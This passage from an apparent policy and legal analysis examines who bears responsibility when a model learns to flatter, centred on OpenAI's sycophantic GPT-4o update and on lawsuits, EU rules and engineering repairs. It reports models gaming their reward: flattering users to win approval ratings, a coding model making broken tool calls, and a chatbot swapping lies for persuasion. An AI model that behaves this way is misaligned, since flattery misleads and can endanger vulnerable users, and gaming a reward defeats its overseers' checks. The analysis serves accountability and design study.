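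A company can follow a test without laundering its agency. Rubel and colleagues contrast two ways in which Uber has prompted its drivers to keep working, and they regard only the second as laundering. The first is to remind drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, which Uber has openly said is meant to encourage driving. The second is to tell drivers that higher "surge" fares are likely, which brings out more drivers and so makes the higher fares less likely. When Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market was setting the price, he obscured the company's part in designing the system. By this standard, OpenAI's account of HH is mostly proper, because the company described its launch decision, called it wrong and admitted that its evaluations had missed sycophancy. A company would be using the responsibility gap to launder its agency if it claimed that nobody could have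 foreseen what its model would learn, when it hadn't tried to find out.

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

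The testers who do a vibe check are in a similar position, since good numbers outweighed their doubts about HH. If a company said afterwards that its testers had failed to name the problem, it would be blaming the people with the least power over the release. OpenAI came close to this when it remarked that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though it took responsibility for the decision.

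### Saying that the model gamed the metric

These cases give critics good reason to object to saying that a model gamed its metric. That wording leaves out whoever chose the metric. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate the part that other people played. The word "gamed" makes this worse because it suggests a cunning that nobody has shown in HH. The company that sets the metric also has the most to gain from this wording.

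But leaving the model out of the explanation also causes problems. When Cursor's coding model learned to make broken tool calls, replacing whoever approved the release would not have changed the reward that taught it to do so. The engineers had to work out what the model had learned, and on which tasks, before they could repair the reward. Knowing who approved a model also doesn't help anyone foresee that it will replace one bad habit with another, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did. Blaming the operators at Three Mile Island similarly drew attention away from the missing indicator.

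Describing what a model has learned can also increase the responsibility of the people around it. Each published case of a model learning to seek approval makes it harder for the next company to say that it couldn't have known. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, that company ought to assume a higher probability of flattery, and so bears a higher degree of blame if it launches without checking.

The critics are right to object to the sentence when it is the whole explanation, but wrong to object to describing the model's part at all. A more accurate version would be that OpenAI trained HH partly on thumbs ratings, that HH apparently learned to flatter from this and other changes, and that OpenAI released it because the test results were good. Newspapers may still shorten this to a story about a model that fooled its makers, much as they reduced Three Mile Island to human error. Companies therefore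 have more reason to avoid the short version in public statements than engineers do in their own notes.

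## What the law asks, and what has to be repaired

Blaming the model for gaming a metric helps a company less in court than in public relations. Most of the rules that could apply to a product loop depend on what the product did to people, what the company told them about it, or what the company knew. A court can therefore usually decide an injured user's claim without determining whether the model, the selection process or the staff found the exploit. That question matters more when a court considers punishment or divides damages between companies, and it matters most to the engineers who have to fix the product.

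### The EU AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider, roughly the company that puts it on the market. The evidence is what the provider writes in its instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. The invented tutor's intended purpose is to help people learn, because that is what the founders tell customers. A private target for how many learners return the next day doesn't change that purpose, and neither do a learner's own hopes.

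This definition helps to determine which duties a provider has, not whether its product worked. If schools use the tutor to assess pupils and steer their lessons, it falls into the Act's high-risk category. Under Article 15, the developers of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release will have to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs shape its later inputs. A tutor that flattered pupils and then learned from their grateful ratings would be in such a loop. The duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by December 2026.

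The wording of Article 15 fits online learning best. It less clearly covers a company that retrains its model offline on the same ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally one.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Because an effect is enough, a provider can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, the provider need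 not have intended the harm either.

But the word "purposefully" may bring back the question of who did the gaming. Training that strengthens flattery because it earned good ratings has no purpose in the ordinary sense, unlike an employee who writes a teaser into the system prompt, so a company could argue that a learned technique isn't purposefully manipulative. A regulator could reply that the word describes the kind of technique, since otherwise the ban would miss much of what "effect" seems meant to cover. The regulator's reading makes better sense of the whole sentence. HH would be a hard case on either reading, because a regulator would also have to show that HH's flattery impaired somebody's decisions and made significant harm likely.

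### Liability for products that change after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so it comes too late for HH and GG. It explicitly treats software as a product. Injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which matters for chatbots, but not a failed exam.

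A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is one answer to the responsibility gap Matthias described. Liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer could have predicted what the machine would do, because its purpose is to determine who pays for the harm, not who is to blame.

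Manufacturers have traditionally been able to avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. A company that keeps changing its chatbot could have used this defence against complaints about later versions. The new Directive removes the defence if the cause was within the company's control and was either software, including an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company has control for as long as it can supply updates. OpenAI could rewrite ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night, so a company in its position would be responsible for every version it released.

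In countries that keep this defence, a manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is objective, so a company can't rely on its own staff's failure to look. A chatbot company would struggle to use this defence for sycophancy after April 2025.

### Chatbots in American courts

California has gone further with AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault. So a company may show a jury what its model learned and how, but it can't rest its whole defence on that.

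The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, rely on this law in a suit against OpenAI. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), their lawyers wrote that OpenAI would be liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful" or autonomous its creation may be. This overstates the law, which removes one defence but still leaves the plaintiffs to prove a defect or negligence. Nelson also died before the law took effect, so the court may have to decide whether it applies.

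The case that has drawn most attention concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, bring claims of negligence and of strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features intended to deepen users' dependency and make sessions longer, including memory, human-like expressions of empathy and sycophancy. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

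The Raines take the same view as the sceptic who held that nothing was gamed because the company got what it wanted. They allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that Adam's death was the predictable result of deliberate choices. They have good reason to call the choices deliberate, since that would support their request for punitive damages, but their design claims don't depend on it. By their account of California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Both tests are about the product, so a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's despair would fail them whether the cause was a badly weighted reward or its designers' orders.

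The Raines cite ChatGPT's tendency to prolong conversations, and the more than 650 messages a day that Adam and the chatbot eventually exchanged, as signs that OpenAI put session length above safety. They also argue that OpenAI had the means to know he was in danger, because its systems allegedly recorded him spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025 and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The engagement figures support the second argument better than the first. Adam's hours would look the same whether OpenAI had selected for long sessions or they were a side effect of something else, so the Raines will need documents showing what the company scored.

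None of this has been proved, and by December 2026 no ruling on the merits of the Raines' claims had been reported. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports OpenAI's defence that Adam misused ChatGPT and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated the case with eleven others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases under one judge without deciding their merits. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, which matters because strict product liability covers products.

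A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got a little further on that point. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims continue. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. According to National Law Review, the court decided that it was for the purposes of her claims, because they focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the judge was ruling only on whether the claims could go ahead. The case settled before the court reached the merits.

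New suits rest on the same theory. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October each filed in their own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. Such a claim depends on whether what a company told people matches what it gave them, and much less on which part of the loop produced any gap. The company's public statements about its aims therefore become evidence.

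### Naming a better design

Proving a design defect can still require examining a product's parts. Plaintiffs often point to a safer design the company could have used, but National Law Review suggests that this may not work for language models, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular reply. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces some words rather than others.

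A product loop offers plaintiffs a way around this. They don't have to explain why the model gave a particular reply if they can point to a choice the company could have made differently, such as how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or a release rule that ignored the testers. Their experts could then test the effect of changing that choice. Retraining a model is expensive, and only the company has the data, so the plaintiffs would depend heavily on what a judge ordered it to hand over.

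A company may not be liable just because it had a better version available. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled for the drug maker Gilead, which was accused of delaying a safer alternative to one of its HIV drugs by patients who conceded that the drug they took wasn't defective. Mondaq's *No Defect, No Duty* reports that the court found no duty to users of a non-defective drug when a manufacturer decides whether and when to develop such an alternative. If judges apply this to chatbots, a user would have to show that HH itself was defective, even if OpenAI had a less flattering candidate available.

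### Engagement targets before a jury

A jury has decided a case about engagement, though none has yet decided one about a chatbot's learned flattery. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing and operating Instagram and YouTube, and that they had failed to warn users of the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said that using the two platforms compulsively from childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

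Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, made the companies' targets part of his case. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lanier produced a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described an aim to raise time spent on its apps by 12 per cent over three years. Lanier also showed jurors a 2022 document that projected a rise in average daily use of Instagram from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026), Zuckerberg answered that these were milestones, not goals, and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors.

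Zuckerberg also testified that Meta had given up its time targets in favour of usefulness, and that people use something more when they find it valuable. This reasoning, reported in Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Social Media Trial* (2026), is close to OpenAI's defence of its return rate. The jury found for Kaley anyway, though the verdict alone doesn't show which evidence persuaded it.

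Jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They didn't have to decide whether an algorithm, an engineer or a manager had found what kept her scrolling. They also had instructions to ignore the content of the posts and videos, since federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Lanier concentrated on features such as autoplay, notifications and endless feeds. People at the companies designed those features deliberately, which makes the features more like the tutor's teaser than HH's flattery. The verdict is therefore a weaker guide to behaviour that a model picked up in training.

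The verdict is also not final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed. The next trial of individual claims, over two teenagers' use of Instagram and Snapchat, ended at the start of November when Snap settled, days after Meta. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Carolina Rossini pointing out that settlements neither admit liability nor set legal precedents. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, told Bansal that the companies have decent arguments on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person.

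Other plaintiffs have lost for reasons unrelated to the source of the gaming. In November a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability.

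### Punishment, and dividing the damages

Negligence depends on what a company could have foreseen. In California, a jury may award punitive damages only if it also finds malice, oppression or fraud, as Kaley's jury did. For a corporation to owe them, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the wrongdoing, authorised it or later approved it.

It therefore matters where in the organisation the fault lies. If training produced the flattery and the people at the launch meeting heard only that the model seemed slightly off, it would be hard to show malice in anyone senior. A plaintiff would have a much better argument if an executive had heard specialists call the model sycophantic and released it to raise the return rate. The argument would also be much better against an executive who restored a version knowing that it flattered people, although he could answer that he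 was replacing something worse.

Georgetown Law's brief on the April update, by four former technologists at American enforcement agencies, says an investigator would want to find out what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before 25 April, who authorised the release, and what score a version needed to pass. The brief calls the episode reward hacking in which "the AI exploits the feedback mechanism", but all of its open questions are about the company.

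Where the fault lies matters in a different way when two companies share a product. Suppose the tutoring company licenses its language model from a supplier and tunes it on learners' ratings. A pupil with an eating disorder suffers serious harm after the tutor praises her dieting. If the supplier's original model praises such dieting in 4 per cent of test conversations and the tuned model does so in 20 per cent, the supplier will say that the tutoring company created most of the danger, while the tutoring company will say that the model was already faulty when it bought it.

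Under the new EU Directive, if the supplier's model was a defective component, both companies are liable, and the pupil can recover the whole amount from either before they divide it between themselves. California's AB 316 likewise applies to companies that develop, modify or use an AI system, while still letting them blame one another. In *Garcia*, the judge also let the mother pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI, but the case settled before that theory was tested.

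### How incident records code such cases

To count these failures, researchers and regulators need categories for them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published frameworks, sorts each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other) and by intent (intentional, unintentional or other). A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. These categories were written for risks described in documents, but someone classifying events could use them too.

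The April update would be awkward to code. HH's tendency to flatter looks like "AI, unintentional". Releasing HH was a human decision, and its harm was presumably unintentional. Restoring GG looks like "human, intentional", if the employees are right that OpenAI accepted GG's flattery to keep its other gains. A loosely supervised selection process fits neither "human" nor "AI", so a coder would probably choose "other". Allowing only one code per event would discard most of this detail, and a count of "AI-caused" incidents would partly reflect the coders' habits.

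The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, avoids the problem by recording less. Each entry names the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. OpenAI would be listed as both developer and deployer in any case about ChatGPT, whether the fault lay in a reward, an A/B test or a manager's target. This format is sensible for a database that depends on news reports, since reporters seldom know which part failed. The entries can help show which companies' products go wrong, but they are of little help to an engineer who wants to know what to change. To be useful to the engineer, a record would need to include the reward signals, the metrics used to decide on release and any warning the staff received.

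### Why one repair is seldom enough

Unlike a court, an engineer has to determine where in the loop the problem lies, because each part needs a different repair. Each repair can also fail in a different way if the company does nothing else.

| Part of the loop | Repair | What can go wrong if this is the only repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Reduce the weight on approval | The gate still picks the version that flatters most |
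| Metrics at the gate | Add a test for flattery | Training keeps producing flattery, including kinds the test misses |
| Launch decision | Give testers a veto | Testers can block only what they notice |
| KPI | Replace the return target with a measure of benefit | The model goes on learning from the old reward |

The best-of-five calculation shows how the first two repairs work together. The expected loss was 1.16 when training had already given the average candidate an appeal of 0.5. Correcting the reward would bring that 0.5 down to zero. A flattery test at the gate could halve the credit a candidate gets for appeal, which would raise the winner's expected usefulness from 0.82 to 1.04 and cut the appeal added by selection from 0.82 to 0.52.

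| Change in intended value | Old gate | Gate with flattery test |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | −1.16 | −0.49 |
| Corrected reward | −0.41 | +0.26 |

Either repair alone removes more than half of the loss, so a company that tried just one might reasonably report progress. But its users would still be worse off than if it had kept the old version. They are better off only if the company makes both repairs. These numbers are invented. In this example, a perfect test for flattery at the release gate would be enough by itself, but nobody has such a test.

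A safety test can also be accurate but cover the wrong situation. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5 show that GPT-4o got 100 per cent on a category of self-harm questions asked one at a time, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. The Raines allege that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely by single questions, though people talk to it at length. If so, a gate that strictly enforced the safety test could still have let the problem through.

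The most direct lesson of HH seems to be that testers should have a veto, since some of them had noticed that something was wrong. But if training still rewards flattery, testers will reject the crude versions over several rounds and may finally approve one whose flattery they couldn't detect. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they filtered their booking chatbot's training data and the chatbot replaced lies with persuasion. Testers who keep blocking versions with excellent metrics will also come under pressure to approve one, especially if their colleagues' bonuses depend on a launch.

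Changing the target removes some of that pressure, but a better target is usually slower to measure. The tutoring company could judge its product team by exam results in June. The team would still have to choose a version this Friday, with only ratings and return visits to go on. Unless it also changes what it looks at on Fridays, it will keep making decisions based on the old proxy. A new target also doesn't alter a model that has already learned to flatter.

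Courts and settlements tend to impose changes on the product from outside. The Raines want a court to order OpenAI to adopt safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. They allege that ChatGPT can automatically end conversations when people ask for copyrighted lyrics, and they object that it didn't do the same when conversations turned to self-harm. Ending those conversations could protect someone in a crisis, whichever part of the loop had caused the bad advice, but it wouldn't stop the loop from making the chatbot more flattering in other conversations.

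Meta's settlement with nearly all the American states in August has a similar limitation. According to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026), the company agreed to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, and part of the deal depends on competitors making similar changes, such as limiting daily screen time. A screen-time limit has the great advantage of holding even if the feed has learned to be compulsive, but the feed can still learn to hold a teenager's attention for every minute allowed. Involving competitors is sensible, since a company that restrains its product alone may lose users to one that doesn't. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements.

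### OpenAI's promises after April 2025

OpenAI's planned repairs dealt mostly with pre-release checks and the launch decision. Besides letting behavioural problems block a launch, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about HH because it expected the changes to be minor.

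The company was vaguer about training. It said in its first statement that it was refining its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it didn't say what would happen to the thumbs signal. Neither list of repairs included the return rate or any other target for the product team. The October 2025 memo that set a goal for daily users suggests that the company kept using such targets.

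OpenAI has visibly acted on some of its promises. It published the results of a sycophancy evaluation with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it had begun to measure the problem. It has also told users about small changes, such as the new system prompt and shorter thinking times of January 2026. These steps suggest that the company took the episode seriously, but they are not independent checks, because OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose what to publish. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

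OpenAI warned at the time that its evaluations wouldn't catch everything, and they later missed the spread of goblins in its models' metaphors. The goblins were harmless, but a new form of flattery could spread the same way if nobody thought to test for it.

The promise to block a launch despite good A/B results is the most important one and the hardest to check. Outsiders would need to know of a version that users liked and testers didn't, and what OpenAI did with it. The company would have little reason to announce that it had held such a version back, and if it released one, the public might hear about the testers' objections only after something had gone wrong, as happened with HH.
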